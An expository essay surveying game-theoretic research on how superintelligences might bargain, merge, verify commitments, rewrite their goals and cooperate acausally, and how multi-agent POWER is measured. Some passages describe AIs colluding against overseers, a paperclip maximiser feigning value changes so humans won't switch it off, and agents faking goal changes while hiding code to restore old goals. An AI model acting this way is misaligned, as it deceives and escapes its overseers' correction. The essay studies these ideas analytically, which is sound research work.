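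The prospect of a merger also gives A a reason to oppose B's growth until they sign. If sabotaging B raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, A's share of the successor's output rises from 50 to 65. After an equal merger, A benefits from the successor's growth. If the successor finds another 100 units, the successor makes 50 more paperclips, whereas if an independent B had found them, A would have got none and faced a stronger rival.

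Overconfidence can prevent an agreement. If A and B each think they have a 90% chance of winning, each expects 54 from war, and no division of 100 units can give both that much. Sharing information might bring their estimates closer, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* describes agents that can reveal private information on condition that others make suitable commitments. Efficient agreements are then possible in equilibrium, though current systems lack the necessary abilities.

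### Commitments that another agent can check

So far, both parties have kept the agreement. Suppose that they must disarm before they build the successor, and neither can see whether the other has done so. If A secretly keeps its weapons and strikes after B has disarmed, the attack destroys 10 units, A gets the remaining 90, and B gets nothing.

| | B disarms | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A disarms** | A 50, B 50 | A 0, B 90 |
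| **A strikes** | A 90, B 0 | A 30, B 30 |

Striking is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both strike and each expects 30. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, which models what happens when each side can verify the other's commitment. Each player submits a program that reads the other's program before choosing an action. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes Tennenholtz's solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy and otherwise defects. If both agents submit this program, both disarm and get 50. If A submits anything else, B's program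 strikes, and A gets at most 30.

This equilibrium is fragile. Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that two such programs will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. A program can avoid this by looking for a proof of how its opponent will behave. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, discuss DupocBot, which cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a set length limit, that its opponent will cooperate with it.

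Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each first needs a proof that the other will cooperate. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both copies cooperate. If it were provable, both copies would find the proof and cooperate, so the theorem applies. Critch adapted the theorem to programs that can search only for proofs of limited length, such as DupocBot.

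Oesterheld's own program cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise does whatever its opponent does against it. It can find this out by simulating the opponent, which may simulate it in turn, and so on. Each simulated copy has a chance ε of cooperating without simulating further, so the chain eventually stops. If ε is 5%, this takes 20 copies on average. The method is harder to use with more players. With three, each program simulates the other two, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that the simulations then multiply, since each starts nearly two more on average.

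Agents that can read each other's code perfectly may still not make peace. Two programs that always strike are also in equilibrium, because neither gains by disarming alone. If the agents can choose how to divide the matter, a 31 to 69 split can be as stable as an equal one, because both still do better than they would in a war.

An agent may also have reason to hold out for more than an equal share, a problem that *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) addresses. Suppose A demands 65 of 100 units and thinks there is a 70% chance that B will accept the other 35 and a 30% chance that B will go to war, which would leave A with 30. A then expects 0.7 × 65 + 0.3 × 30 = 54.5, more than the 50 it would get from an equal division. If B reasons the same way and also demands 65, they fight.

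Real agents would probably have only partial information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led to more cooperation when the more successful programs became more common over time. The researchers are partly worried that AIs will collude against their overseers, and an agreement between two superintelligences need not benefit anyone else.

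*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* is more sceptical. It argues that AIs may have no explicit utility functions to merge, and that reading each other's code might help them about as much as looking at each other's MRI scans would help humans. This is a good objection when the agents have to inspect each other, but it is weaker against Dai's proposal, because the parties could design the third AI to be easy to check. The parties would still have to specify what each of them wants, which might be difficult for an agent without an explicit utility function.

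### Rewriting one's own goal

An agent could also try to win trust by changing its own utility function. The standard argument for goal preservation is that an agent judges any new goal by its present one. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, accept this premise but argue that an agent with rivals may expect to serve its present goal better by adopting a different one. This requires that the agent cares how other agents will treat it and that they can at least partly observe its utility function.

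In the war example, A might start to value staples as much as paperclips so that B will agree to peace. If A gets 50 paperclips this way instead of 30, the change is an improvement by its old goal.

Miller and colleagues tell a story about a paperclip maximiser that humans can still switch off. It gives half the weight in its utility function to its programmers' desires so that they will leave it running, and later gives a third to the flourishing of humanity. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, its utility function no longer favours doing so. It then spreads to nearby galaxies and meets other superintelligences, which form coalitions and fight over resources.

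Whenever a member of a coalition becomes more intelligent, its partners expect it to find better ways to betray them. So it uses much of its new resources to find changes to its utility function that will make the others trust it, whether or not that trust is warranted.

In this story, even allies have reason to worry about each other's optimisation. Suppose an ally improves itself, and A will gain 25 paperclips if the ally is sincere but lose all 50 it now has if the ally is not. A should welcome the improvement only if it thinks the chance of betrayal is below one third.

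An agent would serve its old goal even better if it could convince others that it had changed its goal when it had not. Miller and colleagues therefore expect other agents to demand evidence that is hard to fake. They also consider an agent that sincerely changes its goal but first hides a program that will later restore the old one. After the change, the agent no longer wants the old goal restored, so it has to spend resources searching itself for such programs.

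A sincere change is also risky. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker that form an alliance and both adopt a utility function with half its weight on each product. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave the allies with 50 paperclips and 50 thumbtacks, while submission would produce 150 thumbtacks and no paperclips. Under their shared utility function, these outcomes are worth 50 and 75, so they submit, and the former paperclip maker, having agreed to both changes, now wants there to be no paperclips.

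It could have avoided this by making itself reject any later change that was bad by its original goal. But it would also have to make its liking for thumbtacks hard to remove, or the thumbtack maker would have little reason to trust it.

Which changes help an agent depends on whom it expects to meet. An agent that expects to bargain might make itself hate any share below 80%, although two agents that did this would get nothing from each other. A paperclip maximiser that expects enemies might make itself hate green paperclips, so that they make green paperclips to spite it. Their optimisation would then serve its original goal, which counts paperclips of any colour. Even being unable to lie can be a disadvantage. If an agent that cannot lie is defending a castle and refuses to say whether it is strong, an attacker will infer that it is weak.

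Miller and colleagues present these cases as counterexamples to the orthogonality thesis, because a more intelligent agent will be better at finding useful changes. They say the cases refute only a strong version of the thesis, which holds that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. Bostrom claimed only that such combinations are possible in principle, so his thesis survives. The counterexamples matter more for predicting what goals a superintelligence will have, since one with serious rivals may not keep the goal its makers gave it.

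They expect the largest changes where many AIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources, a slight disadvantage is fatal, and the AIs do not coordinate to limit the competition. Other things being equal, an agent that gives 51% of its weight to not betraying its friends is a more attractive ally than one that gives 50%. Each agent therefore has to keep giving up more of its original goal, and the survivors might end up with almost the same utility function.

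Miller and colleagues also give reasons this might not happen. The AIs might agree to limit the competition, or one utility function might work best near a black hole and another between galaxies. Aggressive agents might also do well against passive ones but badly against each other, so that a mixture of the two persists.

Even if the survivors did converge on a utility function for surviving and getting favourable treatment from others, they would not necessarily be allies, because each would value its own survival and treatment.

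### What merged agents would have in common

Under A's original goal, a successor is valuable only for the paperclips it will make. If an equal successor doubles its output, A gets 100 paperclips instead of 50. If it also changes its goal to making only staples, A gets none. An agent that has sincerely adopted the joint goal also values staples, but still has no reason to welcome optimisation that serves neither product.

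The members of a merged group all work for the same goal, but that goal depends on what each wanted and how strong each was before merging. A paperclip maker and a staple maker of equal strength might build a successor that makes 50 of each. If the paperclip maker had a 90% chance of winning a war between them, they might build one that makes 74 paperclips and 26 staples. If the paperclip maker had met a statue maker instead, their successor might make no staples. Someone who knew only that superintelligences had bargained could reasonably guess that their successor would pursue some weighted combination of their goals, perhaps with a strong aversion to breaking promises, but could not tell what it would make.

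Merged groups could merge again. If a successor that makes paperclips and staples joins on equal terms with one that makes statues and thumbtacks, each product might get a quarter of the matter. Dai's argument implies that this could continue until one agent was left, although groups that can only rewrite their own goals might stop at two, because no trusted third party would be left to verify the last agreement. The final goal would give some weight to the goal of every agent that had been worth bargaining with, which excludes any agent that the others could have overpowered without loss, since it would have had nothing to offer in exchange for a share.

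## Cooperation between superintelligences that never meet, from 2017

Two superintelligences can't bargain, merge or check each other's code if they are so far apart that nothing can pass between them. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) argued that they could still have a reason to serve each other's goals, because each one's choice is evidence of what the other will choose.

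### Twenty letters

The idea comes from a game Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. In Oesterheld's simplified version, twenty people receive the same letter and must each reply with C or D, without talking to one another. A player who replies C adds $2 to each other player's winnings, and a player who replies D adds $5 to their own. Each player cares only about their own money. If all reply C, each gets $38, and if all reply D, each gets $5. But whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by replying D.

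Suppose that the other nineteen players are exact copies of you in identical surroundings. They will choose whatever you choose, so you will get $38 if you choose C and $5 if you choose D, and C looks much better. If the copies differ from you in ways that don't affect their reasoning, such as their skill at basketball, your choice is still strong evidence of theirs. Hofstadter called cooperation on this basis superrationality.

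Better evidence about the other players can remove the reason to cooperate. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who predicts the replies almost perfectly and tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Your own choice then gives you almost no further evidence about theirs, so you may as well defect. If every player hears something similar, most of them defect and the prediction comes true. Oesterheld thinks superrationality matters little between people on Earth for a similar reason: they usually know a good deal about each other and can reward or punish each other's actions.

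It is also unclear how many agents reason like this. When Hofstadter tried a version of the game on twenty friends and colleagues, fourteen defected and six cooperated. One of the six had tossed a coin, and another cooperated because he didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector.

### From twenty players to a large universe

Oesterheld's argument for cooperation with distant agents runs roughly as follows:

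1. The universe is probably large enough to contain a vast number of civilisations that cannot affect one another.
2. Some of their members think about problems like Hofstadter's in much the same way as we do.
3. These agents have various goals, and some of them care about what happens in regions they can't reach.
4. If one of them decides to help the others' goals, this is evidence that the others are deciding to help too.
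5. If they all help, each achieves more of its own goal than if each had served only itself.

He supports the first step by citing the cosmologist Max Tegmark, according to whom an infinite universe is the simplest and most popular model. For the third, he relies on a version of the orthogonality thesis, in which agents with very different goals can use the same decision theory because a decision theory is a method for achieving goals. Twenty sadists who played Hofstadter's game for hours of torture instead of dollars would also do best by cooperating. Superrationality therefore doesn't make agents share final values, though it may lead them to act as if they did.

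To illustrate the last step, Oesterheld imagines an agent that cares only about reducing suffering and lives where hardly any suffering remains. It can reduce suffering by one more unit or create art, science and happy lives worth 100 units to agents elsewhere. A distant art lover has plenty of art around her but also a great deal of suffering, which she could relieve while giving up little of her own goal. If each helps the other, both achieve more of what they value.

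Not every pair of goals allows this kind of cooperation. Oesterheld describes two monarchs in separate universes, each with 100 tons of steel, one of whom wants paperclips and the other staples. Each ton that one monarch uses for the other's product is a ton less for their own, so no exchange can benefit both. The same problem affects the earlier example in which A turned a tenth of its matter into staples and took this as a sign that B was turning a tenth of its own into paperclips. A gained when B had 1,000 units, but B gave up 100 staples and got 10, so B would refuse if it reasoned as well as A.

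Both agents can gain if returns diminish, as they do for the art lover, or if each region is better suited to the other agent's product. But if production becomes more efficient as it grows, each should stick to its own product.

A can help B only by arranging its own region in a way that B values as an end in itself. It can't send matter to B, protect it from attack or keep its options open. Oesterheld gives the example of the Namuhs, a species that cares only about its own members and could not exist under our laws of physics, so nobody in our universe could help them. The values that the convergence thesis predicts are mostly agent-relative, so A can't help B with them unless B also has a final value that A can satisfy from a distance.

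Convergence may still help cooperation indirectly. Oesterheld argues that agents with different goals gather many of the same general resources, so they will rarely be much better at serving their own goals than at serving other agents' goals. They would therefore give up less by helping one another.

### Evidence and causes

Suppose A has 100 units of matter, and its utility is the square root of the number of paperclips in its own region plus the square root of the number in B's. B has the same resources and the same utility function, but for staples. If A makes only paperclips, it gets √100 = 10 from its region. If it makes 36 paperclips and 64 staples, it gets √36 = 6 from its region and B gets √64 = 8.

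| | B cooperates | B keeps to its own goal |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A 14, B 14 | A 6, B 18 |
| **A keeps to its own goal** | A 18, B 6 | A 10, B 10 |

Let p be the probability that B cooperates if A does, and q the probability that B cooperates if A doesn't. A expects 6 + 8p from cooperating and 10 + 8q from keeping to its own goal, so cooperating pays only if

8(p − q) > 4, or p − q > 1/2.

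If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, A expects 12.4 from cooperating and 11.6 from keeping to its own goal. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.4, the expected values are 10.8 and 13.2, so A shouldn't cooperate.

This calculation uses evidential decision theory, under which an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility, given that it takes that action. Sufficiently similar agents should also cooperate under some other theories, such as functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs.

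A causal decision theorist counts only what an action causes. A can't affect B, so A should assign the same probability to B cooperating whichever option A chooses. That makes p − q zero, and A gets 4 more units by pursuing only its own goal. On this view, an agent that cooperates gives up 4 units and gains only evidence that B cooperates too.

The usual argument against relying on such news uses a medical example. Suppose that people with a certain gene tend to chew gum and also tend to die of throat abscesses, while the gum itself gives some protection. In one version, abscesses kill 89% of people with the gene who chew gum and 99% of those who don't. Chewing is sensible for everyone, but it is evidence of having the gene, so evidential reasoning seems to advise against it.

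Oesterheld answers that this correlation comes from a gene that influences the decision, whereas superrationality depends on two agents running similar reasoning. He adds that if someone gives up gum because of a decision theory, the choice is little evidence of whether the gene would have given them a craving for it. The second answer is better for an evidential decision theorist, because evidential decision theory doesn't itself distinguish between kinds of correlation.

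Experiments can't settle the dispute, because if A cooperates and finds that B did too, the causal decision theorist will say that B would have cooperated anyway. Oesterheld cites a survey of professional philosophers about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which an agent's choice is evidence of what a reliable predictor has already done. About 30% gave the causal theory's answer and about 20% gave the rival theory's.

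A superintelligence that began with causal decision theory might not keep it. If it expected to be copied tomorrow, it would have a reason to commit today to cooperating with its copies, because the commitment would cause them to cooperate too. But it would not have this reason to cooperate with distant superintelligences that already exist. If most superintelligences reason this way, Oesterheld's argument applies to few of them. He would exclude the rest from the compromise, since an agent that rejects superrationality won't help just because others do.

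### Weak correlations among many agents

The threshold of 1/2 seems high for two minds with separate origins. Oesterheld replies that if there are enough agents, cooperation can be worthwhile even when the correlation with any one of them is tiny. If cooperating makes each of a billion others one percentage point more likely to cooperate, the expected number of cooperators rises by ten million.

Large numbers don't help by themselves, because an agent's choice is also evidence about those who share its goal. Suppose there are M paperclip makers, including A, and M staple makers, all in separate regions with the payoffs above. A's cooperation raises the probability that each of the others cooperates by d. A gives up 4 in its own region. Each of the other M − 1 paperclip makers is more likely to give up 4 as well, and each of the M staple makers is more likely to contribute 8. The expected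 change for A is

−4 − 4d(M − 1) + 8dM = −4 + 4d(M + 1),

which is positive if d is greater than 1/(M + 1). With one agent of each kind, this is the original threshold of 1/2. With 999 of each, d needs to be only just over 0.1%.

The calculation assumes that A's choice is equally good evidence about both groups. If M is very large and A correlates more strongly with other paperclip makers than with staple makers, cooperation benefits A only if the weaker correlation is more than half as strong as the other. The serious form of the objection is therefore that A's correlation with staple makers may be too weak by comparison. If only near-copies of A reason as A does, and they also want paperclips, A's choice to cooperate is mainly evidence that other paperclip makers are giving up paperclips.

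Oesterheld doubts that only near-copies are correlated, because an agent's goal need not affect how it handles such problems. He points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik have quite different values but agree that non-causal considerations matter. Their agreement is weak evidence about alien superintelligences, though two AIs that explicitly used the same decision theory might correlate more strongly than two people.

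He also considers whether A might be negatively correlated with some agents, so that its cooperation made them more likely to defect. He thinks this is rare, because learning that one randomly chosen agent cooperates normally raises your estimate of how many do. The members of a large group also can't all be strongly negatively correlated with each other. For example, if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always agree.

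Another objection is that this is Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward dominates a decision. Oesterheld compares it instead to a box of a million balls, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. If the chances are independent, the box almost certainly contains some blue balls. A comment on *ECL potential objections and FAQ* (ECL, or "evidential cooperation in large worlds", is a later name for the idea) makes the same point but warns that the outcomes may not be independent, because agents that reason alike tend to make the same mistakes.

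### Beliefs about who else is out there

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) formalises the argument in a model with many agents of several types, where a type is a set of values and a situation. Each agent knows its own type and has beliefs about the others' types. When there are many agents, an agent's action in its own region hardly affects its total utility. The agent should therefore compare what it gains when other types cooperate with what it loses when agents of its own type cooperate, weighting each by how common it believes those agents are.

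Agents can gain much less from cooperation when they disagree about how common each goal is. Such disagreement can arise because an agent may reasonably take its own existence as evidence that its values are common. Suppose that A thinks three quarters of distant agents want paperclips and the rest want staples, while B thinks the reverse. With square-root returns and perfect correlation, the best symmetrical agreement is for each agent to devote 10 of its 100 units to the other's goal, which raises its expected utility by about 5%. If both thought the two goals equally common, each would devote 50 units to the other's goal and gain about 41%.

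| Belief that a distant agent has the other goal | Units each agent gives up | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 41% |
| 25% | 10 | 5% |
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.6% |

The gain falls roughly with the square of the belief because, as the other goal seems rarer, each agent gives less to it and expects less in return. Stuart Armstrong called this a "double decrease". Treutlein finds that the gain falls more slowly if returns are logarithmic, because the first few units devoted to a neglected goal are then worth much more.

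These results assume that the number of agents is finite and that utilities add up across regions. They don't cover, for example, an agent that cares about average happiness across the universe, or one that wants a single proof of some theorem to exist somewhere.

An agent must also know what the others value. This is a severe problem for humans, so Oesterheld recommends actions that don't depend on the details, such as ensuring that future superintelligences reason well about cooperation. He argues that an agent shouldn't serve only its own goal until it knows more, because it doesn't know how common its own goal is either. A superintelligence could presumably make better guesses, perhaps by studying how evolution shapes values. A guess that misses one agent's values slightly may still match another's if the values of distant agents are spread continuously, but it may match nobody's if those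 values form small, isolated clusters.

Learning more can also make cooperation harder. In another of Oesterheld's examples, two agents will each control a machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake. Each can give itself one unit of cake or give the other agent 1.2 units. The first agent values strawberry at 2 and vanilla at 1, and the second has the opposite tastes. Before they know the flavour, both do best to agree that all the cake will go to whoever prefers it. If the flavours are equally likely, each then expects 2.2, compared with 1.5 if each always keeps its own cake. But if they first learn that the cake is vanilla, the first agent gets nothing from the agreement and would rather withdraw. Superintelligences that studied the universe before committing to cooperate could similarly lose some of the gains from cooperation.

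### Too many compromises

Even agents that want to cooperate must settle on terms without talking. As with a merger, the natural method is to maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Treutlein proves that, when utilities add up across regions and the trade-offs between them are smooth, the outcome is Pareto-optimal only if everyone uses the same weights. If the weights differ, two agents could each produce less of something that the other could provide at a smaller sacrifice.

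Oesterheld suggested that the weights should give everyone equal gains, and mentioned scaling each utility function by its variance as a promising approach. Treutlein objected that variance scaling can leave an agent worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In his counterexample, the method requires one agent to give up 1 unit of utility so that another gains 3. The first agent gets nothing in return, so if it were rational and foresaw this, it would not take part.

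Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the agents' gains over what they would get without an agreement. In one of his examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and gets 1 from every unit that anyone spends on her. Bob has 5 units, and spending on him has diminishing returns. Without an agreement, Alice gets 10 and Bob about 3.2. Under the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob and the rest on Alice, so Alice gets 11.3 and Bob about 3.8. This solution follows from a few simple axioms and is well known to economists, so Treutlein thinks distant agents could find it and expect others to choose it.

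That argument is about what is likely to occur to other minds, and the mathematics of equilibrium doesn't replace it. Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, a set of beliefs about everyone's actions under which each agent's action is best for it given what that action implies about the others. He shows that any outcome at least as good for everyone as an ordinary equilibrium without cooperation can be a dependency equilibrium. Many compromises are therefore stable in this sense, as is making no compromise.

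A small mismatch may not matter much. In the square-root example, an equal division of each agent's matter gives each about 14.1. If each instead keeps 64 units for itself, it gets 8 from its own region and 6 from the other, a total of 14. This agreement also needs less correlation. Each agent gives up 2 to gain 6, so it benefits if p − q is above 1/3. With larger mismatches, one side could end up doing most of the giving.

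It is also unclear what would happen without a compromise, because there are no negotiations that could break down. Two agents may still cooperate in a way that hurts a third, so we can't assume that each agent would serve only itself, though that seems natural. If A and B both switch from their usual products to magnets, which they both like, an agent that hates magnets does worse than if they had never cooperated. Treutlein shows that in some cases of this kind, no agreement can both leave everyone better off than they would be alone and keep a smaller group from breaking away.

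The possibility of smaller groups matters most to weak agents because they have little to offer. In a merger, a party that the others can overpower without loss gets no share. Oesterheld argues that distant cooperation should be more generous, because if agent A ignores agents that can't help it, that is evidence that agents A can't help will ignore A. Treutlein is more sympathetic to excluding agents that contribute little and gain a lot. Oesterheld's argument is strongest for a superintelligence that doesn't know how it ranks against others, and this may be true of most superintelligences in a universe they can't observe.

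Estimating the probabilities p and q raises a deeper difficulty, because A has to work out what B will do if A cooperates, while B is trying to work out the same about A. Treutlein concludes that an agent can't neatly separate forming these beliefs from making its choice, since a commitment about how to respond may change what it should expect. Max Daniel, commenting on a draft, gave this as one reason to doubt that the theory has practical implications for humans. Superintelligences might do better by modelling one another in detail, but they would need a good idea of which minds to model.

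### Norms without contact

Some writers have suggested that agents could avoid much of this difficulty by following general norms. Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, considers trade between civilisations that never interact but can reason about each other. He argues that they don't need to simulate one another, because they can write proofs about each other that avoid an endless regress, as the programs that rely on Löb's theorem do. He also thinks it is more efficient for them to ask what the whole "acausal economy" would value, and then produce that, than to deal with one partner at a time.

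Critch's tentative example of such a value is respect for boundaries, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin or a country's borders. A superintelligence that followed this norm would leave alone matter that belongs to another. It would not necessarily be pleased if the other became twice as capable, so the norm is a reason to expect restraint more than support.

Critch's theorems support the claim that agents can cooperate by reasoning about one another. The claims that they share a single economy with common norms, and that these norms include respecting boundaries, are much more conjectural. Suppose a superintelligence A spares a weak neighbour that makes statues, and takes this as evidence that distant superintelligences spare their weak neighbours too. If A cares only about paperclips, it gains only if some of those distant neighbours make paperclips that are worth more to it than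 the ones it could have made from the statue maker's matter. An agent that might itself be a weak neighbour has a better reason to follow the norm, but a superintelligence that has just overtaken everyone nearby knows that it isn't one.

A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* asked who counts as a cooperator, and supposed it was anyone who honestly tries to discover the norms and follow them. That would protect the group from exploitation, but the norms would not cover how to treat superintelligences outside it. Critch does not think acausal normalcy solves the problem of keeping humanity safe. Another commenter agreed, expecting that such norms can be worked out but that humanity is too unprepared for them to matter yet.

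In his paper on the "cosmic host", Bostrom suggests a broader source of norms. He thinks there may well be a normative structure based on the host's preferences or agreements, and that people may have moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that conforms to it and contributes to the wider community. In earlier notes, he recommended being willing to listen and learn, and securing resources to place under the control of cosmic norms later.

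If Bostrom is right, a superintelligence could have a reason to support others that follow the same norms, whatever those others make. But the moral reason would motivate only an agent that cares about morality. The prudential reason applies only if the host can affect the agent's goal or the agent's choice is evidence about what others will do. Bostrom presents the main claims as possibilities, and the content of the norms is even more speculative. They might favour peaceful coexistence or require everyone to stop making paperclips.

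A reply, *What can we say about the cosmic host*, asks how cosmic norms would form and whether the idea is mostly unfalsifiable. It also proposes empirical research, including a study of how current language models respond to the issues it raises. Such a study could show whether the models' answers favour cosmic norms, but because the models learned from human writing, their agreement with one another would be weak evidence about minds that didn't.

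Research on the underlying theory has lost some institutional support. Some of the work took place at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and its predecessor, but evidential cooperation is not currently one of CLR's research priorities, according to its *Overview*.

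## What one agent's power is worth to another, from 2021

Superintelligences that can reach the same matter have a more direct stake in each other than distant ones do, because each can change what the other can achieve. The single-agent formula for POWER measures how well an agent could do, averaged over the goals it might have, and treats other agents as part of the environment. Starting in 2021, a few researchers extended the formula to two or more agents, which let them ask whether one agent's gain in POWER is another's loss.

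### POWER in a game

In 2021 Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* extended the theory to settings with several agents. Alexander Turner, who had led the work on the single-agent version, mentored Stavrianos. The post begins with the example of a team project, where how good a result you can get depends on your teammates. You get the best result you could hope for if they carry out your every order, and one of the worst if they break your laptop. Usually they have their own ideas about the project, and your prospects lie somewhere in between.

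Turner and Stavrianos measure a player's power by holding the other players' strategies fixed, whatever they are, and finding how well the player could do in response. Turner had first thought of using the worst case, in which everyone else works against the player whatever its goal, but he came to think this was wrong.

Each player draws a goal at random at the start and knows its own goal but not the others'. All the players then act at the same time. If σ₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except player i, then

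POWERᵢ = E[ maxₐ uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ) ],

where uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ) is the payoff that player i can expect from action a, and E is the average over the goals it might have. A player's own strategy doesn't appear in the formula. POWER measures the opportunity that the others leave open, and a player who wastes the opportunity has just as much of it.

The main theorem concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total c. It holds that

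POWER₁ + POWER₂ + … + POWERₙ ≥ c,

and that the two sides are equal exactly when every player is already playing a best response to the others. Game theorists call this situation a Nash equilibrium.

To prove this, let Uᵢ be the average payoff that player i gets from its current strategy. Its best response can't do worse than that, so POWERᵢ ≥ Uᵢ. Adding these inequalities for all the players shows that total POWER is at least U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ. This sum is c, because the payoffs add up to c in every outcome. The totals can be equal only if POWERᵢ = Uᵢ for each player, which means that nobody could do better by changing strategy. Any excess over c is the total that players lose by not playing their best responses.

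In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher gets 1 if the coins agree, the other player gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0, so c is 1. If both toss their coins, neither can win more than half the time, so each has a POWER of 1/2, and the sum is 1.

Suppose the matcher always shows heads and the other player always shows tails. The matcher loses every round but could win every round by switching to tails, so its POWER is 1. The other player's POWER is also 1, since it wins every round by continuing to show tails. The sum is 2, and the extra 1 is the payoff the matcher gives up by not switching. If the other player instead shows tails only 60% of the time, the matcher's POWER falls to 0.6. A chess game between two beginners is similar, because each makes mistakes that a perfect player would use to win.

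Stavrianos concludes that players tend to have less total POWER as they get better. There are exceptions, because a player can win more without becoming harder to beat. If the matcher always shows heads, an opponent who switches from always heads to always tails goes from losing every round to winning every round, but the matcher's POWER stays at 1 and would fall only if the opponent became less predictable.

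Adam Shimi, commenting on the post, thought the theorem only formalised something obvious, though he liked it more once he saw why total POWER could exceed c. Turner replied that he had not found it obvious, since he had at first expected total POWER to be constant however the players played. Daniel Kokotajlo worried that if total POWER is greatest when everyone plays badly, the theory seems close to implying that everyone would be better off playing badly, which is false in a game with a fixed total. Turner answered that worse play does make players more exploitable, and that the extra POWER measures this.

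Turner's answer is correct, but Kokotajlo's worry still matters for anyone who wants to use POWER to predict whether one agent will welcome another's skill. Suppose instead that both players get 1 if the coins agree and 0 if they differ. If both always show heads, each has a POWER of 1, and the sum is 2, as it was when the matcher blundered. But here each player receives 1, and the POWER comes from having a reliable partner. The formula gives the same number for a partner's reliability and an opponent's mistakes, although the first source of POWER should grow as the players improve and the second should disappear.

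Stavrianos suspected, without proving it, that when all players have identical payoffs, the sum of their POWER equals the sum of the most that each could have. This is true of the players who always show heads, but not of two players who both toss their coins, who have a POWER of 1/2 each. They too are in equilibrium, since neither can do better by changing strategy alone. So for the sums to be equal, the players have to coordinate as well as share a goal.

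### How scarce power is in games with no fixed total

Stavrianos hoped to establish a general principle of "power-scarcity", that a player usually gains POWER only when another loses it. The constant-sum theorem can't establish this by itself, because it assumes that the players' final values are completely opposed. The paperclip maker and the staple maker meet that assumption if they have 100 units of matter to divide and can't change the total. Once they can fight, trade or invent better machines, the total varies and the theorem no longer applies.

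The earlier choice between disarming and striking is a game of this kind. If both agents disarm, each gets 50, but each could get 90 by striking, so each has a POWER of 90. If B decides to strike, A's POWER falls to 30, while B's stays at 90 because it depends only on A's strategy. If A then strikes too, B's POWER also falls to 30, and the two agents have lost a total of 120 units of POWER.

This is worse for both agents than the scarcity Stavrianos had in mind, while other games are better for both. A commenter pointed out that new ideas can create options that nobody had before, as B's more efficient process did for A when the two could trade. Stavrianos and Turner didn't prove anything about either kind of game.

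The definition also leaves out the power to change what others do. Turner gives the example of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who tears off the steering wheel has fewer options, but forces the other to swerve. Because the formula holds the other driver's strategy fixed, it doesn't count this advantage. Threats and commitments would probably matter a great deal between superintelligences, so this is a serious omission.

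Turner later criticised his single-agent theory for its account of what reward does in training, and this criticism also appears as a warning at the top of his copy of Stavrianos's post. The theorem still holds despite this criticism, because it applies to any agents with payoffs, however they came to have them. But it can't be used to infer a trained system's goals from the rewards its makers gave it.

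### A human and a faster AI on a small board

In *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, the last of three linked posts, Harris and Suo (2022) measured POWER experimentally in a world with two agents whose goals don't have to be opposed or identical. Agent H represents a human and agent A a powerful AI. The world is a board of cells, and at each step each agent moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put.

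They could not simply compute how two perfect players would behave, because a game can have several equilibria, and each agent's POWER would depend on which one they chose. They assumed instead that the AI learns much faster than the human, and ran the following procedure:

1. Draw a reward function for H and another for A, with a chosen correlation between them.
2. Train H to do as well as it can by its own rewards while A moves at random.
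3. Freeze H's policy, and train A to do as well as it can by its own rewards against that policy.
4. Work out how much future reward each agent can expect from every pair of positions.

Repeating this for many pairs of reward functions and averaging the results gives each agent's POWER in each state, where a state is a pair of positions. A has adapted perfectly to H, but H still follows a policy it learned before A became capable. H's POWER therefore measures how well a human could do in a world that an AI had come to dominate.

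A three-by-three board with two agents has 81 states. If the agents always have the same rewards, they have equal POWER in every state, because they receive the same reward at the same moment. H has more POWER when it stands in the centre, where it has the most moves available, and also when A stands there. H has slightly more POWER with A in the centre and itself in a corner (0.921) than with the positions reversed (0.914). Because A is the more capable agent and shares H's rewards, H gains more from A's freedom of movement than from its own.

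When the rewards are independent, meaning that one agent's goal reveals nothing about the other's, H still has the most POWER in the centre, but it now has more when A is stuck in a corner. The correlation between the two agents' POWER across the 81 states is about −0.5, so states that give one agent more POWER tend to give the other less, even though their goals are unrelated. The researchers call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

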